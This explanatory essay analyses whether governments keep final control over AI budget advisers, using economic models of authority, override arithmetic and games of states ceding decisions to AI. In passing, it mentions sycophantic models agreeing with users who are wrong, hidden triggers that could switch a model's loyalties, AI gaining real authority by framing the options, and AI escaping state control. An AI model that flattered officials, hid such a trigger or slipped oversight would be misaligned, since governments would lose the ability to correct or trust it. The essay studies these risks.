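# Would a democratic government keep the final say over a powerful AI system?

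## What it means for a government to have the final say

Elected governments have always taken advice from people who know more than they do, such as economists, generals and doctors. They now also take it from AI advisers, which are AI systems that give officials or politicians analysis, drafts or recommendations on public decisions. Governments that adopt them usually promise that a human will keep the final say. Nobody yet knows whether an elected government can keep that promise once its adviser is nearly always right and rival states do what their own AI advisers recommend.

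Suppose a finance ministry's AI adviser drafts the whole budget. It forecasts tax revenue, reviews every department's request, sets an amount for each of several thousand spending lines and writes the supporting papers. The minister has ten days to review it. She reads the summary, moves some money to a hospital programme she campaigned on, and signs. It is unclear whether she or the AI system decided the budget.

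In law, the minister decided the budget, subject to parliament's vote. But if nobody in the ministry could explain most of the figures, and nobody could have produced a different budget in the time left, then she decided the hospital money and it is hard to credit her with the rest. Suppose her counterpart in a neighbouring country signs an identical draft, but his staff rebuilt the main forecasts on their own and would have sent the draft back had they disagreed. Unlike her, he could have had a different budget, though their signatures look the same. This example goes beyond current practice. So far, AI in finance ministries assists human decisions more than it replaces them, according to *AI in Government*, an overview from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies.

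### Final control

Economists distinguish formal authority, the legal right to make a decision, from real authority, actual influence over the outcome. Real authority tends to go to whoever holds the information.

Both ministers have formal authority, but the hurried one lacks final control. Final control is a government's practical ability to understand, refuse and change what an AI system does, and to withdraw the system, with consequences it is willing to accept. Understanding means being able to find out why the draft cuts road repairs by a tenth, well enough to notice if the reason is bad. Refusing means rejecting that cut and having a workable alternative. Changing means altering what the system does from then on, for instance by instructing it to stop treating maintenance as an expense that can wait. Withdrawing means no longer using the system and still producing a budget.

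The words about cost matter as much as the four verbs. A minister can always refuse in the sense that she can cross out a number, but she will rarely do it if that means missing a legal deadline or frightening the government's lenders. There is no sharp line, because the consequences a government will accept depend on how much it cares about the matter, so it may have final control over pensions but not over road repairs.

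European law comes fairly close to this definition. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article includes a general power to intervene in a system's operation, but it contains little else about changing how the system works and nothing about the losses a refusal may cause.

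A power to refuse is also worth little to someone who cannot tell when to use it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), oversight counts as effective only if a person has an action available that would avert the risk, knows that the risk is coming and which action would help, can carry it out, and wants to. The hurried minister can decline to sign and presumably wants a good budget, but she lacks the necessary knowledge.

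*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) draws on imperial China, where emperors had the final say on everything but could not read every report from the provinces. After the An Lushan rebellion of the eighth century, the Tang court wanted to send military orders faster than the regular bureaucracy allowed, so it gave the job to palace eunuchs. The eunuchs began as messengers but came to choose which reports reached the emperor first, and so which problems counted as urgent, even though his legal powers had not changed. Niu expects the same shift in influence where AI systems retrieve the documents, summarise them and write the draft, because approving a polished draft takes less work than reconstructing the record behind it.

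Niu's modern data are weaker evidence than the history. Between 2016 and 2024, countries with more administrative capacity and more digital administration tended to have fewer publicly recorded AI failures. This could be because efficient offices absorb errors before anyone outside sees them, but it could equally be because they make fewer errors. Counts of public incidents cannot show which explanation is right.

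### Four steps from informing to deciding

A government can depend on an AI adviser to different degrees. At the lowest, the system supplies facts, forecasts or summaries, and people work out what to do. In France, a language model (a system trained on text that can read and write ordinary prose) processed many of the parliamentary amendments to a budget bill in ten minutes, according to slides from the OECD. South Korea's budget ministry is building a broader tool, due for full use from May 2027. Kim's *기획처, AI 예산 어시스턴트 도입…“유사·중복 사업 잡아낸다”* describes an "AI budget assistant" that draws on past budget requests, fiscal statistics and internal reviews. An official might ask it whether two programmes overlap.

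Even at this stage, officials can lose sight of how a system reaches its results. Machine-learning forecasts can be quicker and more accurate than older ones, but slides from PEMPAL (2025), a network of public-finance officials, describe the models as "black-boxes" whose assumptions and calculations nobody can fully understand. The OECD reports that Sweden's financial management authority is trying to get accuracy without that drawback by using models that show the logic behind their forecasts of national income.

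An AI system recommends when it proposes a course of action. South Korea is moving to this step too. Its budget ministry was due to begin looking for cuts to the 2028 budget in November 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Budget ministry to start early review of 2028 spending cuts* (2026), the ministry plans to have AI assistants review the candidate cuts and "develop reasonable solutions" from similar cases abroad. The 2027 proposal contained 88 spending cuts worth 44.2 trillion won, about $33 billion. Russia is not a democracy, but its finance minister, Anton Siluanov, describes a similar arrangement. He said in April that AI serves as a "prompter" on how to distribute spending, while the specialist who makes the decision has the last word (RIA Novosti, *Силуанов рассказал, как Минфин использует ИИ при подготовке бюджета*, 2026).

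A recommendation becomes a default when it takes effect unless someone acts to stop it. In the ministry of the example, the adviser's figures would enter the budget at midnight on Friday, except any the minister had objected to. Budgets already contain automatic rules that don't use AI. South Korea's new Future Response Fund automatically captures tax revenue above the normal growth trend and releases it in instalments later, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea plans 820 trillion won 'super budget' focused on AI and youth*. Replacing the fixed formula with a model's yearly judgement would create an AI default, but people would lose the chance to read the formula in advance and argue about it.

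In the arrangement with the least human control, the AI system decides and acts without a human approving each decision or having a chance to stop it. For example, a treasury might let a system move unspent funds between departments every night, within limits that parliament set once.

A government cedes a decision when it lets an adviser's recommendation settle the matter, whether by law or by habit. On paper, the hurried minister's adviser only recommends. But she has ten days and no alternative draft, so its figures stand unless she changes them, and it comes close to deciding the lines she never reaches. When a government cedes a decision by habit, there may be no document that records the change.

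How much this matters depends on what the ministry cedes. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They note that a group can lose control at a low level and keep it at a higher one. They think AI can reasonably help to set operational goals, which people can check soon afterwards, but they are much warier about strategic goals, which organisations set rarely and can hardly ever prove wrong. A ministry can find out within the year that its fuel duty forecast was wrong, but it can't rerun a decade to see whether the country should have spent more on schools and less on submarines.

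### Making the decision and switching off the system

Making the final decision is different from being able to alter or switch off the system. Public promises tend not to distinguish between the two. Siluanov's "last word" is about decisions. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was talking mainly about the systems when he said in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* that humans must "always retain control" over them.

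A government may have either kind of control without the other. A minister could overrule her AI adviser every day but be unable to change it, because a foreign company trains and runs the model. There are few such companies. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in an April 2026 speech, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, that five of them control 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from around 60 per cent a year earlier. A government could also own its system outright and keep a working off switch, yet follow every recommendation the system makes.

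To refuse an AI system's recommendation, a government needs people who can judge it, and to switch the system off, it needs people who can do the work instead. Relying on the system may leave it with fewer of both over time. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) lists dependency among the drawbacks of handing public tasks to AI, since institutions lose expertise and the delegation becomes harder to reverse. The loss of skill has some experimental support. Chin and colleagues cite three randomised trials in which people worked with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. Without the assistant, they solved 57 per cent of fraction problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had it. But these were short trials, and fractions are very different from public finance, so the results are a poor guide to what happens in an office over ten years.

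Organisations do sometimes reverse a decision to hand work to AI. Klarna, a payments company, reported in 2024 that AI was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and cut its staff; it later admitted it had gone too far and began hiring again. A ministry that had lost its budget analysts would probably find them harder to replace than customer-service staff. According to Kim, the Korean ministry expects the opposite of erosion, because officials who spend fewer evenings searching through files should have more time for policy judgement. AI can also help outsiders check the government's work. Oh reports in *셀병합 없애고 항목별로 쪼갠다...정부 예산자료 'AI 친화형' 전환* that the ministry has reformatted its budget papers so that AI tools can read them accurately. The ministry also now publishes these papers before parliament reviews the budget, whereas it used to publish them only after parliament had passed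 it.

### What AI systems can do in December 2026

An AI adviser able to draft a national budget would be a modest step beyond current systems. The strongest models write software, search and summarise long records, draft reports and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Kendall said that in about seven years models had gone from tasks a toddler can do to surpassing PhD-level intelligence, and that their capabilities, which once doubled every eight months, were now doubling every four. If the trend holds, by the end of 2027 AI will finish in hours work that takes software engineers weeks. Chin and colleagues describe an espionage operation in which the AI model Claude carried out a large share of the tactical work by itself, faster than any human team could. Companies already use their models to help build the next ones. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that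 evaluates advanced models, wrote in November that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The Institute also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

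### Two expectations

One view is that politicians will keep overruling experts, as they always have. Correctly predicting a budget's effects has never been enough to get it adopted, because a budget also determines who pays, and ministers answer to voters and coalition partners for that. On this view, a better adviser, such as a powerful AI, would improve the advice without changing the politics.

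The other is that competitive pressure will keep a government from overruling the AI, because rivals that delegate more to AI would gain too much of an advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that competitors who let AI guide their decisions will outpace those who refuse, and that control will be lost through a series of small, sensible-looking choices, each of which saves time or money. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) extends the argument to armed forces and suggests that each state might do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in command. The rivalry is evident in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), which reports the British warning alongside the position of President Trump, who has made winning the AI race against China a top priority and dismisses international guardrails.

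If a government lost the final say over a powerful AI system, the change might not be visible from the outside. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a scenario in which oversight boards and democratic institutions may stay in place but struggle to control the AI systems that carry out policy, partly because reviewing those systems may itself require more AI.

These arguments depend on incentives, and they are harder to make about budgets than about battles. A commander who is slower than the enemy may lose in minutes, but a country with a slightly worse budget than its neighbour suffers over years, through slower growth and higher borrowing costs, and may never find out that the AI's draft was better. Competitive pressure could therefore constrain armed forces long before it constrains finance ministries.

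The override rate is the share of an AI adviser's recommendations that the responsible humans depart from. If override rates hold up as advisers improve, and governments overrule their advisers on large matters without visibly losing ground to rivals, that would suggest politics is carrying on as before. A government that dropped a system that worked well, and managed without it, would be stronger evidence. If override rates fall as rivals delegate more, that would suggest competitive pressure is at work, especially if governments that refused to delegate suffered measurable losses and then gave in.

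The override rate alone is weak evidence of who has the final say. A rate near zero may mean that the advice is good and the minister agrees with it, that nobody could judge it, or that refusing it would have had serious consequences for her. Niu adds that the system may be agreeing with the minister, because developers train many models on human approval and such models tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong. She would rarely need to overrule an adviser like that. A high rate is ambiguous too, because officials can override often and badly, or contest minor items while leaving the large sums unchanged. To interpret an override rate, one has to know whether the overrides improved the decisions and what consequences the officials faced for making them.

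## Models of advice: how a minister can sign without deciding

A minister who never overrules her adviser may be careful, hard-working and rational. Economists explained why in the 1990s, when they were thinking about human subordinates. A minister who knows less than her adviser often does best by approving his proposals, and the better his advice, the less she gains by investigating for herself. Most of this reasoning also applies to AI advisers, and it holds even for a country with no rivals.

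### Why an uninformed minister approves

The standard account is Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Applied to a ministry, its model has a minister who wants to shorten hospital waiting lists and an official who searches for a scheme on her behalf. Several schemes are possible, and at first they look alike. They actually differ in how well they would serve the minister and in how much they would benefit the official privately, for example through easier work or a better career. At least one would be so bad for the minister that she would rather do nothing than pick at random.

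The minister and the official then both investigate. Each either learns exactly what every scheme is worth or learns nothing, and more effort raises the chance of learning. If the minister learns, she picks the scheme she likes best. If only the official learns, he recommends the scheme he likes best. She may not know whether it is also her favourite, but she approves it because his favourite is on average worth something to her, while a blind choice of her own could be a disaster. The official then has real authority over the choice, although the minister keeps her formal authority.

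How hard the minister tries to inform herself depends on what she would gain. Suppose her best scheme is worth 100 to her. If the official finds an answer half the time, and his choices give her on average 60 per cent of that value, relying on him is worth 30 and knowing for herself adds 70. If he finds an answer 99 per cent of the time and his choices give her 95 per cent, relying on him is worth about 94 and her own knowledge adds only about 6. In general the gain is (1 − αe)B, where B is the value of her best scheme, e is the chance that the official is informed, and α is the average share of B that his choices give her. She will not spend more effort than that gain justifies, so she learns less when the official is more often informed or his choices suit her better.

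An official's accuracy alone doesn't make it rational for a minister to approve his advice. If he were informed 99 per cent of the time but his choices gave her only 40 per cent of B, she would gain about 60 per cent of B by knowing for herself. She also needs some reason to think that his goals roughly match hers.

An overloaded minister checks each adviser less, because attention she gives to one is attention she can't give to the others. Aghion and Tirole find that the best-run organisation is always somewhat overloaded, because a boss who is too busy to interfere gives her subordinates a reason to show initiative. A minister advised by AI is unlikely to get that benefit, since software doesn't work harder when she is distracted. She would lose control and get little in return.

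Haste has a similar effect. Suppose the minister can start checking only once the proposal is on her desk, and each day of delay loses a day of the scheme's benefits. The adviser's scheme is worth 90 per cent as much as her own best scheme, and a day's study gives her a one-in-ten chance of finding the better one. Ignoring interest, she should sign without checking unless the benefits will last more than about 90 days. If the adviser's scheme were worth only half as much as her own best, the threshold would fall to about 10 days. Most budget decisions last a year or more, so by this reckoning a finance minister should usually do some checking, though in an emergency she often should not.

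A subordinate in government also answers to several bosses at once, and models of this case are less pessimistic. When the bosses share a goal, each is tempted to leave the checking to the others. When they want different things, as coalition partners and parliamentary committees do, each has more reason to become informed, and any of them with a veto may use it. But a clever subordinate may play them off against each other.

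Formal authority is still useful to a minister who knows very little. In one variant of the model, she knows that one of the schemes would harm her but not which, and the official can prove what he claims. She can then refuse to sign until he has ruled out the harmful one. A ministry could do the same with an AI adviser by demanding evidence that its staff can verify, but this doesn't work for a forecast that nobody else can check.

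Aghion and Tirole also suggest measuring real authority by counting how often the boss overrules her subordinates. They warn that the count will mislead if subordinates hold back proposals they expect her to reject. A low override rate can therefore be a sign that the minister is powerful.

### Handing the decision over

A minister who is going to approve anyway might consider delegating the decision. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that she should prefer delegating to asking for advice, as long as the adviser's interests don't differ too much from hers relative to her uncertainty. Foerster and Habermacher (2025), in *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets*, describe a trade-off between losing information and losing control. An adviser with different aims has reason to slant his reports, so the minister doesn't learn everything he knows. If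 she delegates, he uses all his knowledge, but to pursue his own aims.

Suppose the right sum for a programme could be anything from 0 to 100 million. The adviser knows the right sum and always prefers to spend 10 million more. If the minister delegates, she overspends by 10 million every time. If she asks him for a figure, he will inflate it, and she will expect him to. He can credibly tell her only whether the right sum is above or below 30 million. She then sets 65 million or 15 million, and her typical error (the root mean square) is about 18 million. If he prefers to spend 30 million more, he can't credibly tell her anything. If she ignores him and sets 50 million, her typical error is 29 million, which is slightly better than delegating and overspending by 30 million.

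Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is a problem for governments that promise to keep a veto, but the result depends on the model's assumptions. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, mention a model by Marino in which a veto helps even when the adviser's bias is small, because it deters him from proposing certain poor projects. The case for delegating also assumes that the adviser slants his reports strategically. If officials can test how an AI adviser reports, and inspect the evidence behind its figures, the minister loses less by keeping the decision and listening to its advice.

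Garfagnini and colleagues study yes-or-no decisions. When the minister has no information of her own and the adviser is only mildly biased, listening to his advice and then deciding herself leads to exactly the same decisions as delegating to him, so her signature changes nothing. When she has some information of her own, listening is better than delegating, because she can follow the advice where her evidence is inconclusive and ignore it where her evidence is strong. In this model, a ministry benefits from keeping the final say if it employs people who know the subject.

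Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2020), in *Competence versus control*, think information is only part of the problem. A competent agent is hard to control even when the government can see what it is doing, because the benefits it can create, or the trouble it can cause, give it leverage. Governments therefore face a dilemma between competence and control. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* applies this dilemma to AI and describes a "failure by success". Early gains in efficiency encourage a government to use the system more widely and distract it from the growing difficulty of taking the work back. The paper adds that the usual theory assumes the boss writes the contract, whereas governments often buy AI on terms that vendors set. Much of the leverage over a ministry would then belong to the company that runs its AI adviser.

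### The arithmetic of overruling and checking

Suppose the minister and an AI adviser have the same goals and choose between two options, one of which is right. The adviser is right 90 per cent of the time and the minister 70 per cent. Their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely.

The minister and the AI disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. Only the AI is right in 27 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.3), and only the minister is right in 7 per cent (0.1 × 0.7). So they disagree in 34 per cent of cases, and the AI is right in 79 per cent of those. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99 per cent, they still disagree in 30 per cent of cases, but the AI is right in 98 per cent of them.

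A minister who overruled the AI at every disagreement would reduce the government's accuracy to her own 70 per cent, so she can improve on the AI only by choosing when to overrule it. With the weaker adviser, she should do so when she is more than 90 per cent sure of her answer, provided that such confidence is usually justified. With the stronger one, she has to be more than 99 per cent sure, and few people can justify that much confidence about a budget. How well officials choose in practice is an empirical question.

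The result does not depend heavily on the independence assumption. If the minister struggles with the same hard questions as the AI, they disagree less often, and she is right in an even smaller share of the disagreements. If she knows things missing from the AI's data, she is right in a larger share. But even if she were right every time the 90 per cent adviser was wrong, the adviser would still be right in 75 per cent of their disagreements.

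The minister can order a full review and have her staff rebuild the analysis instead of trusting her own judgement. Suppose a review costs 5 and catches every error.

| Adviser's accuracy | Cost of a wrong decision | Average loss that a review prevents | Net gain from reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 99% | 100 | 1 | −4 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |

When a wrong decision costs 100, review is no longer worthwhile once the adviser is more than 95 per cent accurate. When it costs 1,000, the threshold is 99.5 per cent. These figures assume that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, review just breaks even in the two cases where it was worthwhile.

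It seems sensible for a minister to review the few decisions with the highest stakes and sign the rest, provided the ministry can tell in advance which ones they are. That may be difficult because a small change to the wording of a benefit rule might cost more than a new motorway.

Somebody has to establish that the adviser is right 99 per cent of the time. If each review looks like a waste of money, nobody orders any, and after a few years nobody knows whether the figure still holds. Random checks are a fairly cheap solution. If the error rate were 1 per cent or higher, a random sample of 300 decisions would be free of errors at most 5 per cent of the time, so a sample without errors is good evidence that the rate is lower. Reviewing the sample would cost 1,500, compared with 25,000 for every line of a 5,000-line budget.

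### What accuracy cannot settle

These percentages assume that a decision has a right answer, which is true of a forecast of fuel duty but not of the choice between schools and submarines. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, that choice depends on α, which measures how closely the adviser's goals match the minister's. A record of accurate forecasts can't establish that.

AI systems also arrive with priorities built in. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, tested how far language models would change their recommendations in 20 two-option management decisions when the circumstances gave them good reason to. Park compared one model before and after its developer had trained it towards goals such as safety and honesty. The training made the model much less able to switch its recommendation, and it changed which stakeholders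 the model favoured without making it neutral. Leading commercial models were about as rigid as the trained model, or more so. Park concludes that better prompts can't remove these limits, and that an organisation partly settles which trade-offs stay negotiable when it chooses a vendor. The scenarios came from business, so they are weak evidence of how a model would divide a national budget. But a finance ministry that bought such a model would also be partly settling which trade-offs stay negotiable.

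The adviser may also choose the options. Park argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still sign off on everything. For example, a minister who chooses between two draft budgets that both cut road repairs approves the cut without having decided to make it.

The question of legitimacy would remain even if the adviser shared the minister's goals and showed her every option. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) collects the objections that political philosophers have made to rule by experts and applies them to an AI authority far more capable than the people it governs. David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that someone should be in charge because they know more. John Rawls holds that political power needs a justification that citizens can follow, and they may be unable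 to follow the reasoning of a much cleverer system. Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that power is always used kindly.

Joseph Raz offers the most promising reply. He thinks an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on reasons they already have. They need not understand its reasoning, so a good record may be enough. Rost answers that people must still be able to judge the record for themselves, and doubts that they can when the gap in ability is very wide.

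Rost objects to AI systems with binding authority, and an AI adviser has none. Defenders of the adviser can say that the voters chose the minister and the minister chose to listen, as she might listen to a good economist. This seems right as long as she could have rejected the advice. If she lacks final control, Rost's objections apply to her adviser too, whatever its legal status.

### When refusing looks like malpractice

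Voters may care less about legitimacy than about results. Carl Shulman, who studies the consequences of advanced AI, made the case for AI advisers on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, using the COVID-19 pandemic as his main example. Officials often delay because they fear blame for unusual action more than they value the lives it would save. Governments therefore spent too little on vaccines before trials had finished, and some European countries haggled over prices at a cost Shulman puts at 10 or 100 dollars for every dollar saved.

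A trusted and publicly visible AI adviser would change who gets the blame. A politician who followed its advice could cite it if things went wrong. Shulman says that "you look much worse to the voters when you go against the advice". 80,000 Hours' summary, *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, goes further. It says that refusing to fund measures of proven value would look like malpractice, and it compares ignoring good AI advice to fabricating a balance sheet. The idea is that people stop forgiving errors of judgement once everybody can say what good judgement would have been.

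The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objects that some social questions may be unanswerable without experiments, however clever the adviser. Shulman replies that some people already forecast such things better than others, so there is something to know. Wiblin also doubts that the public would trust even an adviser with an excellent record. Shulman thinks leaders' trust matters more at first. Leaders can have allies build or audit their systems, they want policies that work, and they can change what they do themselves before convincing everyone.

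Wiblin's third objection is that politics is about power. An opposition party might ask an AI adviser how to delay a vaccine until after the election. Shulman answers that many people would find this horrible, and that the tactic works only because voters blame the wrong side. If even 5 per cent of voters used AI to work out who was responsible and switched their votes accordingly, the incentives would change greatly.

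This answer is convincing when nearly everyone wants the same outcome, as with a vaccine, but much less convincing in disputes about who should pay higher taxes, where the two sides want different things.

Shulman also requires that rival parties be able to check that the adviser is honest, or have people they trust check it for them. He thinks it is very hard at present to rule out a hidden trigger that would switch the loyalties of a model from another company or country. He also says that large economic events offer few independent cases to learn from, since the world has only one history. He expects AI to forecast the economy much better than people do, but much less well than if it could study many separate economies. A budget's largest effects are of this kind, so the public proof his argument relies on would take longest to arrive for them.

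If Shulman is right, a government could lose final control while every safeguard stayed in place. The minister could still understand the adviser, refuse its recommendation and write her own budget, but she would expect to lose office if things then went badly. Voters would be punishing her for departing from a recommendation that few of them could evaluate either, which weakens the case for calling this democracy at work.

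### Losing the people who could say no

The cost of a review depends on the staff who carry it out, and a ministry that rarely orders reviews is likely to keep fewer reviewers. In the earlier example, the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, and a review costs 5 and prevents an average loss of 10. If analysts leave or get out of practice, so that a review costs 20 per cent more each year, then after four years it costs slightly more than the loss it prevents. The ministry now has good reason to sign without checking, even though the adviser hasn't improved, and signing without checking gives it even less reason to keep its remaining analysts.

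The same loss makes it harder to overrule the AI. If the minister's unaided accuracy falls from 70 to 60 per cent, the AI is right in 86 per cent of their disagreements, up from 79. Aghion and Tirole suggest that bosses keep control of decisions in areas they know well from experience. A government that stops doing its own analysis would have fewer such areas each year.

A ministry can keep its reviewers skilled by counting the value of practice when it decides what to review. A review that costs 5 and prevents a loss of 1 may still be worth ordering if it keeps a team able to catch an error that would cost 1,000. But the expense appears in this year's budget, while the benefit may never be visible, so a finance ministry looking for savings would be tempted to cut these reviews.

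### Several advisers instead of one

A government could consult several AI advisers and compare their answers instead of checking one adviser closely. If three advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three choose the same wrong option in 0.1 per cent of cases, and they disagree in 27 per cent. At the earlier prices, reviewing only the disagreements costs 1.35 per decision on average, and undetected errors add 0.1. The total is 1.45, compared with 5 for reviewing everything and 10 for reviewing nothing.

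Competition may also help with the problem of goals. An opposition party or a parliamentary committee could instruct its own adviser to find what the minister's draft leaves out. Shulman hopes that AI systems trained by political opponents will give the same answers to factual questions, and that voters will find the agreement persuasive because the opponents agree on so little else.

This plan has a weakness, because AI advisers may make the same errors. Their developers train them on much of the same text, use similar methods and may overlook the same things. Suppose that all three advisers are wrong together in 5 per cent of cases, that their remaining errors are independent, and that each is still right 90 per cent of the time. They now disagree in only 14 per cent of cases, but they agree on a wrong answer in 5 per cent, and those errors alone cost an average of 5 per decision. With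 those errors included, reviewing only the disagreements costs 5.7 per decision, more than reviewing everything.

Park's results give some reason to worry about this. Models from different companies were all rigid, though that doesn't prove they would make the same mistakes. Rival systems may agree because they are right or because they share a blind spot, and a ministry can tell which only if it can work out some of the answers without them.

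## Models of competition: when a rival's delegation forces your own

To keep final control over an AI adviser, a government has to pay analysts to do work the adviser could do, and delay decisions while they check. If the government has no rivals, it can weigh the expense and delay against the errors the analysts catch. If a rival state drops its checks and gets faster or better decisions, the government also has to count what it loses by falling behind. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that loss is large enough to determine the government's decision.

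### A game with two states

Suppose two rival states each choose whether to leave decisions to humans or cede them to AI. If neither cedes, each gets 3, in units that stand for everything its government values. If only one cedes, it gets 4 because it decides faster, and the other gets 0. If both cede, each gets 2, because neither has an edge and both have given up something they value. A state that cedes also runs a risk r of losing control of the system, which would lower its total by L, so ceding subtracts r times L on average. Let L be 10.

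If the rival keeps decisions with humans, a state gets 3 by doing the same and 4 − 10r by ceding them to AI, so ceding is better when r is below 10 per cent. If the rival cedes, the state gets 0 by keeping decisions with humans and 2 − 10r by ceding, so ceding is better when r is below 20 per cent.

| Risk of losing control | If the rival keeps human decision | If the rival cedes | Stable outcomes |
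|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | keep 3, cede 3.5 | keep 0, cede 1.5 | both cede |
| 15% | keep 3, cede 2.5 | keep 0, cede 0.5 | both keep, or both cede |
| 25% | keep 3, cede 1.5 | keep 0, cede −0.5 | both keep |

At 5 per cent, ceding is the best choice whatever the rival does. Both states therefore cede, even if neither is reckless or deceived, and get 1.5 each. They would have got 3 each if both had refused.

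When r is 15 per cent, two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither state gains by changing its choice alone. Which one happens depends on what each government expects of the other. A state should keep human decision only if it puts the chance of its rival ceding below 10r − 1. This threshold is 50 per cent when r is 15 per cent, but only 20 per cent when r is 12 per cent. So at 12 per cent, a government that is 70 per cent sure of its rival's restraint should still cede.

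At 25 per cent, a state should keep decisions in human hands even if it is certain that its rival will delegate them to AI. It would fall behind, but it prefers that to the gamble of delegating too.

The two thresholds are 1/L and 2/L, so they shrink as L, the possible loss, grows. If L were 100, they would be 1 and 2 per cent. Governments may not reason this way when they fear a rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggests that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. In the game, a government would insist on a limit that low only if L were about 330,000.

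These payoffs are invented, and much of the disagreement about competitive pressure is about whether the real ones look like them.

### What inspection and better estimates would change

If each state could see whether the other had ceded, each could promise to keep decisions in human hands for as long as the other did, and to cede otherwise. The threat to cede is believable when r is below 20 per cent, because a state whose rival has ceded then does better by ceding too. A state that cheated would get 4 until its rival noticed and followed, and 2 after that, while still running the full risk. When r is 5 per cent, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than three-quarters of the period the game covers. Inspection can therefore sustain restraint even where both states would cede if each chose only once, without seeing the other's choice.

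A more detailed model gives similar results. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two AI firms that can speed up or pause at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The further the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, the greater the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Both firms race if the danger is low and hold back if it is high, and in between either pattern can last. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research is faster or the firms are more patient. It is harder when a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

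Inspecting a government's use of AI would be difficult. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Decisions ceded to AI would be even harder to count. An inspector can find a data centre, but she would struggle to establish whether ministers still read the drafts they sign. She could ask for a log of the times officials overrode the AI, but a government could stage some overrides to deceive her.

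Better estimates of r would help in some cases and hurt in others. If the true risk is 25 per cent and both governments believe it is 5, they both cede and get −0.5 each instead of 3. If the true risk is 5 per cent and both believe it is 25, they both keep human decision-making and get 3 each, twice what they would get if they knew the truth. But if only one of them overestimates the risk, it gets 0 while its rival cedes and gets 3.5. A government therefore has some reason to distrust a rival's warnings about the risk.

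Even reliable research can leave some states worse off. Suppose the risk r is equally likely to be 0 or 30 per cent, and nobody knows which. The average is 15 per cent, so the states get 3 each if they trust each other and 0.5 if they don't. If scientists settle the question in public first, the states cede when the risk is 0 and keep human decision when it is 30 per cent, and they get 2.5 each on average. The research therefore gains 2 for each state if they distrust each other and loses 0.5 for each if they already trusted each other.

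So far, losing control has harmed only the state that ceded. An AI system that escaped one government's control might also harm other states, so suppose a loss of control in either state lowers both states' payoffs by 10. If the losses add up, neither threshold moves, because each state faces the danger from its rival's system whatever it chooses. The outcomes get worse, however. At a risk of 8 per cent, a state that cedes alone gains 0.2 and lowers its neighbour's payoff by 3.8. The neighbour could pay the state far more than 0.2 to hold back and still be better off. It also has a motive to make threats, and *Superintelligence Strategy* expects states to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

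If the disaster can happen only once, because it would leave nothing more to lose, the upper threshold rises from 20 to about 28 per cent. A state whose rival has already ceded may face the disaster anyway, so its own decision to cede adds less danger. In the extreme case, two governments rely on the same model with the same hidden flaw, so both systems would fail together. Once one has ceded, the other adds no danger by following, so following is its better choice however large r is. A shared danger gives states more reason to reach an agreement, but it doesn't make restraint the better choice for a state that acts alone.

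### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known early model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins, and the chance that its AI works safely equals its level of precaution. Human checking is a precaution in this sense, because it slows a government down and makes disaster less likely.

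The danger depends on how much the teams dislike losing to each other. Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, and abandoning every precaution helps a team in the race as much as rising from the lowest capability to the highest. If each team considers losing to the other as bad as a disaster, each takes half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams, it is 80 per cent. If two teams mind losing only half as much, they take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

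Information about capabilities can make the race dangerous again. If the two less hostile teams each learn only their own capability, a team that finds it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and the chance of disaster rises from 0 to 56 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the chance is 42 per cent, because a leader with a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own.

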